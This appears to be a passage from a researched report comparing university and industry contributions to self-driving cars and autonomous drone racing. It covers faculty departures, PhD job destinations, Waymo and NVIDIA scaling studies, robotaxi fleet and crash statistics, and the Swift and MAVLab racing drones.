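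NREC is still part of Carnegie Mellon, but it is hard to say how much research the university lost. The centre's work was close to practical use, so losing these engineers may have harmed basic research less than losing the same number of professors would have. Uber had much of the engineers' university expertise to itself for five years, but it gained no lasting lead and then gave up developing self-driving cars.

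### What departures do to students

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on what happens when professors leave. Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who had joined companies or started their own. They found 211 who did so between 2004 and 2018, including 70 who also kept a university post. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Carnegie Mellon lost the most professors, 16, all of them tenured.

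The people leaving were increasingly influential. Until 2011, each year's leavers accounted for about 5% of the citations to AI professors at the universities they left. By 2018 the share was almost 19%.

Gofman and Jin then identified 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI start-ups. For each university and graduating year, they compared the number of founders with the share of AI professors who had left in the previous six years. They controlled for lasting differences between universities and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. In effect, they tested whether a university that lost more professors than usual later produced fewer founders than usual, compared with other universities.

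When the average yearly departure rate of tenured AI professors was two percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, about 5% fewer graduates founded AI start-ups. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures four to six years before graduation was also associated with a 20% drop in the start-ups' early funding, or $1.66 million for an average start-up.

The evidence fits a loss of specialised teaching. Departures one to three years before graduation, when students were more likely to know the professor, had no clear effect on the number of founders. Gofman and Jin think this is because those students had already learned something from the professor, while students who arrived after a departure missed the teaching altogether. Departures had the strongest effect for professors of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and for leading computer science departments. The effect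 appeared among graduates with master's degrees and doctorates, but not clearly among those with only a bachelor's degree.

Other explanations are possible, and Gofman and Jin test several:

- **Better students might have gone elsewhere.** But the universities that lost professors did not attract fewer winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships.
- **Professors might have taken their best students with them.** In that case, the most recent departures should have mattered most, and they did not.
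- **The university or its city might have been in decline.** But there was no similar fall in other information technology start-ups, and 87% of the AI founders set up in a different city anyway.

The study is careful, but the professors did not leave at random, so another cause could still explain the results. For instance, companies that hired a university's professors might have started recruiting its graduates a few years later. Gofman and Jin consider this unlikely because companies already knew about the leading departments.

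The numbers are also small. An average university in the sample produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% fall means one fewer founder every 30 years. More than half of the university-years had no founders, which makes any percentage effect rather fragile. The results held up under a different mathematical treatment of the counts, but zeros cause much the same problem there.

The study includes only tenured and tenure-track professors, and counts just six who went to Uber from all North American universities, so it misses most of the NREC staff. It also measures start-ups rather than research. A university could produce fewer founders and still make as many discoveries, or the other way round.

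### Where new PhDs go

Universities can replace the people they lose if enough new researchers stay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a survey of university departments in the United States and Canada to show where people with new AI doctorates found work. Its chart gives these numbers, with the percentages worked out from the totals:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Total, including government |
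|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 (49%) | 72 (47%) | 154 |
| 2015 | 77 (63%) | 42 (34%) | 123 |
| 2022 | 280 (77%) | 79 (22%) | 362 |
| 2024 | 288 (65%) | 145 (33%) | 442 |

New PhDs have therefore moved towards academia since 2022, but about two-thirds still go to companies. The report's summary is slightly wrong to say that the share going to industry "has stayed flat", because the number stayed nearly flat while the share fell by 12 percentage points. The summary also attributes all of the growth to academia, although academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates.

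Stanford HAI sees these figures as a challenge to the idea of a brain drain. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that companies are taking an ever larger share of new researchers. But the trend covers only two years, and the 2024 split only returns to roughly what it was in 2015. The academic figure also does not separate permanent posts from short research contracts. Not every department responds to the survey, and the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) gives an average response rate of 73% for US institutions.

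Gofman and Jin studied professors rather than new PhDs. A department could hire more young researchers while losing the senior ones who would have trained them. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that 90% of responding departments had lost at least one faculty member that year, though some had presumably retired. The departments also expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors.

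### Would companies have started anyway?

In 2004, DARPA believed there would have been little progress without the contest or "substantial new investment". It had an obvious interest in thinking so, and DARPA (2014) acknowledged that the effects of its contests were not easy to quantify.

Thrun's career is better evidence. According to *Say Hello to Stanley*, a magazine profile of his team, he had never considered building a self-driving car until he saw the 2004 race go badly. His team won the 2005 race, and in 2009 he was running Google's project with a team drawn from the 2007 race. Without the contests, Google would have needed a different leader and different engineers, and Page might not have been persuaded that the technology was ready.

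Carmakers would probably have taken much longer. Larry Burns, General Motors' head of research at the time of the Urban Challenge, told New Equipment Digest that car company chiefs expected the technology to arrive between about 2030 and 2040. He thought Google had brought the industry forward "by at least a decade". Burns was then a consultant for Waymo, so he had some reason to be generous. His estimate also concerns Google, so it is evidence of the contests' effect only if Google would not have started without them.

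On the other hand, much of the basic knowledge already existed. ALVINN had followed real roads in the 1980s, and by 1997 experimental vehicles had travelled thousands of miles with computers doing much of the driving. Computers and sensors would have kept improving without DARPA's desert race. After 2012, deep learning made cameras far more useful for recognising cars and pedestrians, which would surely have tempted some technology company to try building a self-driving car.

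Without the contests, companies would probably have started in earnest in the mid-2010s, perhaps five years after Google did. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than a delay of decades or no delay. A delay of decades would require every technology company to have been as cautious as the carmakers. Google, meanwhile, would have had to start without Thrun and the others it hired from the contests for there to be no delay. A company starting in 2015 would have had better software to begin with, but far fewer engineers who had built a complete self-driving car.

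## How robotaxi companies turn money and data into better driving

In 2007 a university team could build one car that drove itself around an air base for a few hours. A robotaxi company needs thousands of cars that drive every day, and it has to pay for them long before it makes a profit. The argument that companies will nevertheless progress faster rests on a cycle:

1. **Capital pays for vehicles.** Waymo borrowed $5 billion in autumn 2026. It plans to use some of the money to expand its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026.
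2. **Vehicles record driving.** Their sensors capture what every nearby road user did. Most of this is uneventful, and NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, estimates that developers typically train on just 10% of it.
3. **Recordings train models.** Engineers adjust a neural network until its predictions match what people actually did on the road.
4. **Simulations and road tests check the models.** A new version has to cope with recreated scenes before it drives on real streets.
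5. **Better driving allows a wider service.** New areas bring in fares, along with recordings of unfamiliar streets, and the cycle starts again.

If the cycle works, a company with customers should steadily pull away from university laboratories, which have neither fares nor fleets.

### Waymo's scaling study

The best public evidence that data and computing improve driving comes from Waymo itself. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for a scaling law, a measured formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data and the computation used. Researchers had already found such laws for language models, but it was not obvious that driving would follow one.

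The networks in the study used the output of Waymo's perception software instead of camera images. This software had reduced each scene to the positions, speeds and headings of road users, together with lane lines and traffic lights. From five seconds of this information, a network predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. It repeatedly chose the next small movement from a fixed list, similar to the way a language model chooses the next word.

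The training data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, all driven by human safety drivers. Waymo cut the recordings into 541 million overlapping examples. It then trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

The researchers wanted to know how best to divide a fixed amount of computation. A larger network needs more computation for each example, so it gets through fewer examples for the same total. If the network is too small, it cannot capture the patterns in the data, and if it is too large, it has not seen enough examples to learn them. The lowest error lies somewhere in between. Baniodeh and colleagues found this point for seven different totals, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. With C for computation, the results were:

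- The best model size grows as C^0.63.
- The best number of training examples grows as C^0.44.

Suppose a company has ten times as much computation as before. The best model is then 10^0.63, or about 4.3, times as large, and it needs 10^0.44, or about 2.8, times as many examples. A network with 10 million parameters and 50 million examples would grow to 43 million parameters and about 138 million examples. (Multiplying 4.3 by 2.8 gives 12, not 10, because the two exponents come from separate fits, with margins of error of 0.08 and 0.06.)

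The error itself followed a power law with a constant added:

error = a × C^b + L

Here a, b and L are numbers fitted to the results, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. L is the error that remains however much computation the company uses. The formula fitted much better with L than without it, so the gains were already beginning to flatten. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this was mainly because of the limited dataset, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of each scene. Human behaviour may also be unpredictable beyond a certain point.

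They also found that the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same amount of computation. Driving networks therefore need a lot of data for their size, perhaps because so much of the data shows cars going straight ahead. This should favour companies with fleets. The best networks are also small enough to run quickly on a car's own computer.

### From prediction to driving

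A network that predicts recorded driving well may still drive badly. When researchers score it against a recording, its mistakes have no consequences, because the recorded car stays on the correct path. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next, so if the car drifts towards the kerb, it has to recover from there.

For its closed-loop tests, Waymo gave each network a route and a little extra training, then put it in control of a car in 30-second simulated scenes. Ten times a second, the network generated 128 possible paths, and the software chose one to follow until it generated the next set. Some of the surrounding road users repeated their recorded movements, while others reacted to the car. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

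Failures fell as the computation used for the original training rose, following a curve like the one for prediction error. This is good evidence that spending on data and computing improves driving in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues say their range of computation was too narrow to establish a power law for these tests. A car also scores better on their measure if it makes progress like a human driver, which is only partly the same as driving safely.

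More importantly, the study did not test the whole cycle. Waymo left out every mile its cars had driven autonomously, so the results cannot show that carrying passengers improves the system. The potential supply of data is still very large. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, they cover the study's 5.6 million miles in about ten days.

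It is less clear how useful those miles are for training. A network trained to imitate its predecessor mostly reproduces what the predecessor could already do. But a robotaxi also records the people driving around it, and Waymo tested the value of such recordings in a small experiment. It trained networks on the movements of every road user except the Waymo car, then measured how well they predicted the Waymo car's movements. Ten miles of observing other road users improved the predictions about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by safety drivers. If that held for the driverless fleet, a week's driving would be equivalent to roughly a million demonstrated miles. The estimate is very rough, since all the observations in the experiment came from cars with a safety driver at the wheel.

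### The data open to universities

University researchers have far less driving data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of several widely used open datasets. Two newer ones are larger: a collection from 25 countries, described in NVIDIA's *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* (2026), and L2D, a German dataset announced in *LeRobot goes to driving school* (2025).

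| Open dataset | Hours of driving | How many times larger Waymo's study was |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 15 | 30,000 |
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 | 780 |
| nuPlan | 1,282 | 350 |
| NVIDIA Physical AI | 1,727 | 260 |
| L2D | More than 5,000 | Almost 90 |

Hours are a crude measure because the datasets contain different kinds of data. *ReDrive* (2026) notes that only 120 hours of nuPlan include the full set of sensor recordings. Waymo's study used simplified scenes rather than raw sensor data, so the fairest comparison is probably with Waymo Open Motion, which has a similar format.

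To collect the L2D driving dataset without a robotaxi fleet, Yaak fitted cameras to 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities and recorded for three years, according to its article *LeRobot goes to driving school*. The recordings include learners' mistakes as well as their instructors' driving, which could help a system learn to recover from errors.

Companies release driving data for their own reasons and tend to keep most of it. NVIDIA's *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026) describes 80,000 hours of video as training data for the company's own driving model, Alpamayo. NVIDIA's open collection is about 2% as large. The company also acknowledges that running a fleet for months is impractical for academic researchers.

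### How much the extra data helps

Whether this gap matters depends on how quickly the benefits of more data run out. Naumann and colleagues tested this at NVIDIA. The three lead authors were interns, two of them from the University of Toronto and New York University. The team trained an end-to-end system to plan the next three seconds of driving from camera images. The training sets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours, each twice as large as the last. The test drives were recorded in other places, so the system could not rely on memorising the roads.

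They measured how far the predicted path ended from where the human driver had actually gone. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, this formula fitted the results:

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^−0.396

At 8,192 hours the formula gives about 0.58. The first 8,000 or so hours therefore removed 42% of the error, but unlimited data would take it down only to 0.543. Further gains become extremely expensive:

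| Further reduction in error | Extra hours of driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 |
| 3% | About 29,000 |
| 5% | About 273,000 |

These estimates may be too low. When Naumann and colleagues applied the formula to the smaller datasets, it predicted that the system would need only 4,793 hours of data to perform as well as it actually did with 8,192.

A university could plausibly collect enough data for most of the improvement, but the last few per cent would require a company's fleet. At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, 273,000 hours of driving would cost about $8 million, excluding the cars. That is far less than a $5 billion loan, but more than most laboratories could spend on one experiment. A robotaxi service probably needs those last few per cent, because a system that drives well almost all the time is still not safe enough to carry passengers without a human driver.

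Companies can also improve their systems by using larger networks. A network with 31.5 million parameters needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match what one with 18.4 million parameters had achieved with 8,192 hours. The floor of 0.543 therefore reflects the limits of the smaller network rather than of driving systems in general. Universities can use larger networks too, if they can afford the computing.

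The closed-loop results were much less encouraging than Waymo's. NVIDIA put its systems on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic and measured how far they drove before leaving the road. The distance increased until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre. Naumann and colleagues attributed the plateau partly to the systems' small errors, which took them into situations that human drivers had rarely recorded. Neither a larger planning module nor altered training images solved the problem.

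A likely reason Waymo's and NVIDIA's results differ is that their systems had different tasks. Waymo's networks received a tidy description of the scene and five seconds of history, while NVIDIA's had to interpret a simulator's artificial images with no memory of what had just happened. If so, more recordings help only once the rest of the system is good enough to use them. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest instead that earlier studies found little connection between prediction and driving because they compared networks with different designs. That does not explain NVIDIA's result, because Naumann and colleagues kept the design the same and changed the amount of data.

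The type of recording also matters. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a study by Zheng and others of 30,000 hours of driving, in which adding rare situations improved performance considerably. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) is an attempt to get more from the same recordings by training networks to predict how the whole scene will change as well as what the driver will do.

### What universities can learn from small datasets

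University researchers have used open data to ask why self-driving systems fail. For *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues at New York University and South Korea's Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology started with Waymo's open data. Their simulator could not handle traffic lights or overpasses, so they had to discard scenes containing them. That left about 90,000 nine-second scenes, or 225 hours.

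One network learned to imitate human drivers. Its performance in closed-loop tests improved with more data but levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or only 50 hours. Another network learned by trial and error in the simulator. It had far fewer collisions, and with at most 10,000 scenes it covered 99% of the distance to its goal.

Jeon and colleagues then trained simple programs, called probes, to extract from each network's internal activity its predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. As the training data grew, the imitating network got better at ignoring distant vehicles. But in near-collisions, the networks registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected these predictions inside the network, its planned path usually became safer.

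Waymo would presumably find this useful too, and its engineers may already know it from private tests, but anyone can read and build on the university result. Trial and error in simulation also makes a fleet less valuable, because the network learns from its own simulated driving instead of relying on recordings. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a version of this approach in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. Canadian public programmes provided most of the funding, and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, supplied the computing. Such work depends more on computers than on cars, though the simulator still has to resemble real streets.

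### Rides, empty miles and remote help

Waymo's commercial service completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to official filings analysed by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was about 51,000 a day, and 50% more than in September 2025. Growth during 2026 was slower, with weekly rides in September only 8% above April's peak.

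In the third quarter as a whole, the cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the second, while the number of rides fell by 3%. The cars had no rider for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%, so more than four-fifths of the additional miles were driven without a rider.

Hubbard suggests several possible reasons. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or sent them to prepare for service in new areas. It had also stayed off freeways for more than two months and returned to them gradually from the end of July, which may have left cars in the wrong places. Empty driving still produces recordings, so it could help the system learn while making the business less profitable. It also means mileage can rise quickly without a similar rise in demand.

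Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times during the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. The cars can still be called autonomous if the staff give advice rather than steer, but the help adds to the cost of each mile.

Cars needed help at the same rate in the second and third quarters. If more driving automatically led to better driving, we might expect the rate to fall. But two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and the return to freeways could have made the driving harder.

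### Crash rates

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove further. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable filings. Miles driven without passengers do not explain the whole improvement, because collisions per ride also fell by about 29%.

California counts any contact, however slight. Human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper, so comparing 6.0 with the collision rate in police records would be unfair to Waymo. Researchers have tried to make fairer comparisons in two ways:

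- **Police records.** Waymo's safety researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, published a study in 2025 of 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They estimated human crash rates for the same areas, giving more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drove most. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or a death.
- **Insurance claims.** The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars from the same postcodes. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Claims avoid some of the gaps in police records, because people who want compensation have a reason to come forward.

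The differences are large enough that modest errors in the comparison would not reverse them. But Waymo employees co-wrote both studies, which cover only a small part of the driving so far. Lambert puts the total at 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, nearly five times as many as Kusano's team examined. Most of the newer miles came after Waymo expanded to more cities, and they include freeway rides for the public.

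Even the larger total is too few miles to show whether robotaxis have a lower death rate than human drivers. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over the same distance, and a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla can collect recordings from the cars it sells to the public, which gives it a larger source of data than any robotaxi fleet. Yet it has not led the race to develop self-driving cars, which suggests that the amount of data alone doesn't decide who leads.

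Tesla's driverless cars covered 558,000 miles in their best week up to late October 2026, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the spring. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed victory over Waymo using figures for Austin alone, where Tesla drove 438,000 miles in a week, against an average of 406,000 for Waymo. But Lambert points out that the comparison used Tesla's latest week and a Waymo average that was about four months old.

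Tesla's robotaxi mileage is growing very fast. The total driven without a safety monitor in the car rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. On 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous miles", but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving.

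By a rough calculation, Tesla would have reached only about 4.6 million driverless miles by mid-October, even if it had matched its best week in every week from early September. To reach 10 million by December, it would then have needed to average more than 800,000 a week. That is possible at its rate of growth, but the announcement may instead have included miles with a monitor on board.

Kothari reports that Tesla's fleet has grown from 10–12 cars in June 2025 to more than 1,300, most of them in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles. Tesla started faster partly because it had better computers and AI methods, some of which others had already invented. Using cameras without lidar may have made each car cheaper to build but delayed driverless service.

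China also has large robotaxi operators. Baidu, a search company, reported that its Apollo Go service provided 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, and more than 250,000 a week at its peak that October. Waymo averaged about 357,000 a week in California alone in September 2026, but Baidu's figure is nearly a year older, so the comparison doesn't show which company is ahead now. Pony.ai, a smaller company, announced in November 2025 that its newest cars were earning enough in Guangzhou to cover their operating costs. That calculation leaves out most of the cost of the research needed to develop the cars.

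### One area at a time

A robotaxi company whose system works in one place cannot immediately sell it everywhere. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 US metropolitan areas in October 2026 and was preparing to enter about a dozen more, as well as ten other countries. Within each area, its cars carry passengers only inside a boundary. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Waymo extended its Los Angeles service to Torrance and its San Diego service to La Jolla.

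The software may have learned enough to drive outside these boundaries. NVIDIA's predictions improved with more data even on unfamiliar roads, so some driving skill must carry over from one place to another. But Waymo also relies on detailed maps, has to check that its cars can cope with local conditions, and in California needs the state's permission. The state approved a large expansion in August 2026, and the area covered by Waymo's filings grew from five counties to 18. Waymo expected to open service there gradually.

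All this slows the cycle. A software improvement can reach every car at once, but a new city needs vehicles, depots, maps and local support before it brings in any fares. The freeway pause also shows that a company can lose part of its service area after opening it.

### Missed forecasts and companies that gave up

The industry's leaders expected much faster progress. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin thought ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in a ride service by 2021. In 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but more than seven years after the prediction it has about 1,300.

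NVIDIA's results suggest one reason for these mistakes. Early gains from data come quickly, so a company that extends the trend will expect to finish soon. But the remaining errors involve rare situations and take far more driving to remove. Executives also had a motive to set ambitious dates, which helped them attract investors and engineers.

Three large projects ended before the cycle could pay for itself:

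| Company | Main backers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Uber | Uber agreed to hand it to Aurora in 2020 |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen | Closed in 2022 |
| Cruise | General Motors | Lost its California permits in 2023; General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 |

Argo closed mainly for financial reasons. Ford had concluded that profitable driverless cars were a long way off, and it wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion. It moved its effort to driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner. The model of Aghion and colleagues would predict something similar, because in it a firm puts its researchers on the project that is closer to market.

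Cruise failed after it had started carrying paying passengers. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise soon halted its operations nationwide. This cut off its fares and driverless miles while most of its costs continued. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on robotaxis.

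Cruise had plenty of capital, engineers and recorded driving, but they were evidently not enough. Waymo has driven for longer, on more carefully chosen routes, and its owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, can absorb losses. In 2024 Alphabet reported an operating loss of $4.4 billion for the group of ventures that includes Waymo. No university could absorb losses on that scale, and few carmakers would accept them for a business that might take another decade to become profitable.

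## What universities and companies each contributed to drone autonomy

Small drones cost far less to build and crash than robotaxis, and universities have kept up with companies much better in drones than in cars. The clearest evidence comes from racing, which is the closest to a controlled comparison. In the main recent contests, every team has flown the same aircraft with the same sensors and computer, so the results depend on software rather than on who could afford better equipment.

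The comparison leaves out large manufacturers such as DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market. The 14 finalists at a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi came from university laboratories, research institutes and start-ups, according to Kumar's *AI drone beats human pilot in Abu Dhabi’s $1 million prize*. The races can show how far a small laboratory can get, but not whether a large company would have made the same progress sooner if it had tried.

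### From a crawl to 100 km/h

The first autonomous drone race took place at a robotics conference in South Korea in 2016, where the fastest drone flew at less than half walking speed. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, give the top speeds since then:

| Year | Event | Top speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Conference race, Daejeon | 2.2 |
| 2017 | Conference race, Vancouver | 2.5 |
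| 2018 | Conference race, Madrid | 7.2 |
| 2019 | Conference race, Macau | 9 |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot | 33 |
| 2022 | Swift against human champions | About 79 |
| 2025 | Abu Dhabi | 102 |

The tracks differed, so the speeds are only a rough guide to progress. The jump in 2019 came when the defence company Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League offered a $1 million prize. *AlphaPilot* explains that most autonomous drones at the time flew slowly, close to hovering, to sense their surroundings and have time to avoid obstacles.

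The Micro Air Vehicle Laboratory (MAVLab) at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands won $1 million in a professional drone race with an AI-piloted drone, but the drone still lost to a human pilot (Pressman, 2019, *First Ever Pro Drone Race Gave an A.I.-Piloted Aircraft the $1 Million*).

### Swift

In 2022 a system called Swift became the first to beat champion pilots head to head. Researchers at the University of Zurich built it with colleagues from the chipmaker Intel, so the university did not do it entirely alone. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how it worked:

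1. **Finding its position.** Swift's software estimated the drone's movement from camera images and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Such estimates drift badly at high speed. A neural network therefore looked for the corners of the racing gates, and the software used a map of the track to correct the position.
2. **Choosing a command.** A second, much smaller network took in 31 numbers, including the drone's position, its speed and the location of the next gate. It produced four: the total thrust and the rate of turn around each of three axes. Human pilots control the same four quantities.
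3. **Practising in simulation.** This network learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It gained points for approaching the next gate, keeping the gate in view and flying smoothly, and lost points for crashing.
4. **Correcting the simulation.** The real drone flew the track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded exactly where it was. The researchers measured how its sensors and movements had differed from the simulated ones, added those errors to the simulator and trained the network again.

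The last step seems to have mattered most. When Kaufmann and colleagues added realistic errors to the simulator, three alternative methods could not complete a single lap. The researchers admit the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. The alternatives did better once they had data on the sensor errors too, but Swift was still the only one to complete the track reliably.

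Three human champions practised on the track for a week and then raced against Swift. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race beat the best human time by half a second. It lost ten races, eight after a collision and two because it was slower.

Swift had an inertial sensor, while the expert pilots had only video, but their cameras took four times as many pictures a second. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for the pilots, so some of its advantage came from faster reactions. It also flew tighter lines through the sharpest turns.

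### The 2025 race in Abu Dhabi

Swift had raced in its makers' laboratory. In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held a contest in which the organisers designed the drone and the course. They banned outside tracking systems and did not let teams measure the track precisely. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, and had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide.

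MAVLab beat 13 other AI teams in the main time trial, then knocked out three former champions of the Drone Champions League. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* gave the drone's top speed as 95.8 km/h, slightly lower than the figure in the table above, which comes from a later paper by Bahnam and colleagues.

The human pilots' mistakes helped MAVLab's drone win, but the drone was also clearly faster. It finished the two heats before the final in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. Two of the pilots it beat recorded times in other heats, and the best of these was 19.71 seconds. None of the three pilots it beat recorded a finishing time against it, and the official results show no time for either side in the final. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) quotes a MAVLab team member as saying the drone crossed the line first.

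Software quality made a large difference. A rival team with the same aircraft reached only 43.2 km/h in the time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), but still won podium places in several categories. Two other AI drones raced against human pilots in the quarter-finals and failed to finish.

### How MAVLab's drone worked

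Like Swift, MAVLab's system had separate parts for working out where the drone was and deciding what to do. The camera took 90 pictures a second. The software predicted where the next gates should appear, cut out that part of the picture, and used a neural network to mark the pixels that belonged to a gate. Bahnam and colleagues trained this network mainly on artificial pictures, made by pasting gates onto scenes such as warehouses and car parks. After finding a gate's corners, the software calculated the drone's position from the gate's known size and location.

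The part that flew MAVLab's drone was more unusual. Swift's network output a target rate of turn, and a conventional program calculated how fast each motor should spin. MAVLab's network sent commands straight to the four motors 500 times a second, which let the drone fly closer to its physical limits. The network had three layers of 64 artificial neurons, small enough to run on the drone's flight-control chip.

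MAVLab also had to work without the motion-capture system that Swift's developers had used to correct their simulator. Instead, it randomly varied the simulated drone's physical properties, such as drag and motor response, during training, often by as much as 40–50%. A network that could fly all these variations had a good chance of flying the real drone.

Crashes also knocked the camera out of position. After a repair, the team flew a cautious lap, then ran a program that adjusted its estimate of the camera's angle until the predicted gates overlapped as closely as possible with those in the recorded pictures. The team could therefore use the drone's flight data instead of an expensive piece of laboratory equipment.

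Some problems appeared only at racing speed. Sharp turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer beyond its limit of 16 times the force of gravity, and the software lost track of the drone's position. Bahnam and colleagues programmed it to ignore the sensor at such moments and use a prediction from a mathematical model of the drone instead. The network that won the time trial had crashed in two of four flights before this change and completed all three flights after it. Seven flights are very few, but the team also found from recorded data that the model would have tracked the drone correctly during an earlier crash.

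### A method from spacecraft research

The idea for the control network came from ESA's Advanced Concepts Team, which studies emerging technologies. Engineers on the ground usually plan a spacecraft's manoeuvres in detail, and the spacecraft only carries them out. The ESA team wanted one onboard system to both plan and carry out the manoeuvres, but the standard calculations needed far too much computing power. The team found that a neural network could imitate the results of these calculations with a small fraction of the computing power.

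Testing the networks in space would have been difficult, so ESA used MAVLab's drones instead. The first versions learned from mathematically optimal examples. They flew perfectly in simulation but crashed in reality, because no model matched the real drone exactly. The researchers therefore turned to reinforcement learning, which improved the networks' speed and robustness.

This fits Nelson's argument about unexpected uses quite well, since a company making racing drones would have been unlikely to pay for research on spacecraft guidance. By the OECD's definitions, the ESA work was probably applied research because it had a practical aim, but its first famous success had little to do with that aim.

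### The 2026 races

By January 2026, TII Racing, from Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute, had overtaken MAVLab as the fastest team, with a lap of 12.032 seconds against MAVLab's 12.832, according to A2RL. A researcher on the winning team told Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, that the team was about two and a half years old, while some of its rivals had worked in the field for more than a decade.

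A new team with enough money can evidently catch up quickly. The Zurich and Delft groups had both published their methods, which probably made this easier. MAVLab has also released the code and data behind its 2025 win, and *Science Robotics* published the details in October (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*).

The human pilots also regained their title. MinChan Kim of South Korea beat TII's drone five races to four after it clipped a gate in the deciding race. Kim often let the drone take an early lead and waited for it to make a mistake. Unlike the drone, he could also recover after a collision.

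Anduril, a US defence company, started its own contest in 2026, the AI Grand Prix. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that about 3,000 teams entered, 15 reached a semi-final in California, and ten qualified for a final in Ohio, planned for November. Like the DARPA contests, the AI Grand Prix lets outsiders show what they can do, but Anduril also used it to find engineers to hire. The company offered $500,000 in prize money, and Semafor described a job there as part of the top prize.

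### Why small laboratories could win

The most important reason is that a racing drone can get nearly all its practice in a simulator. Swift's main training took 50 minutes on a workstation with one gaming graphics card. A drone alone on a track mainly has to deal with physics, and the gates don't move, so its developers don't need the huge store of driving recordings that a robotaxi company has.

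Real test flights are also cheap. The Abu Dhabi drones weighed less than a kilogram, and a team could often repair one and fly it again during the competition. The organisers supplied the aircraft, so a university did not need a factory. The main inputs were therefore wages and ingenuity, much as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, and universities compete best under those conditions.

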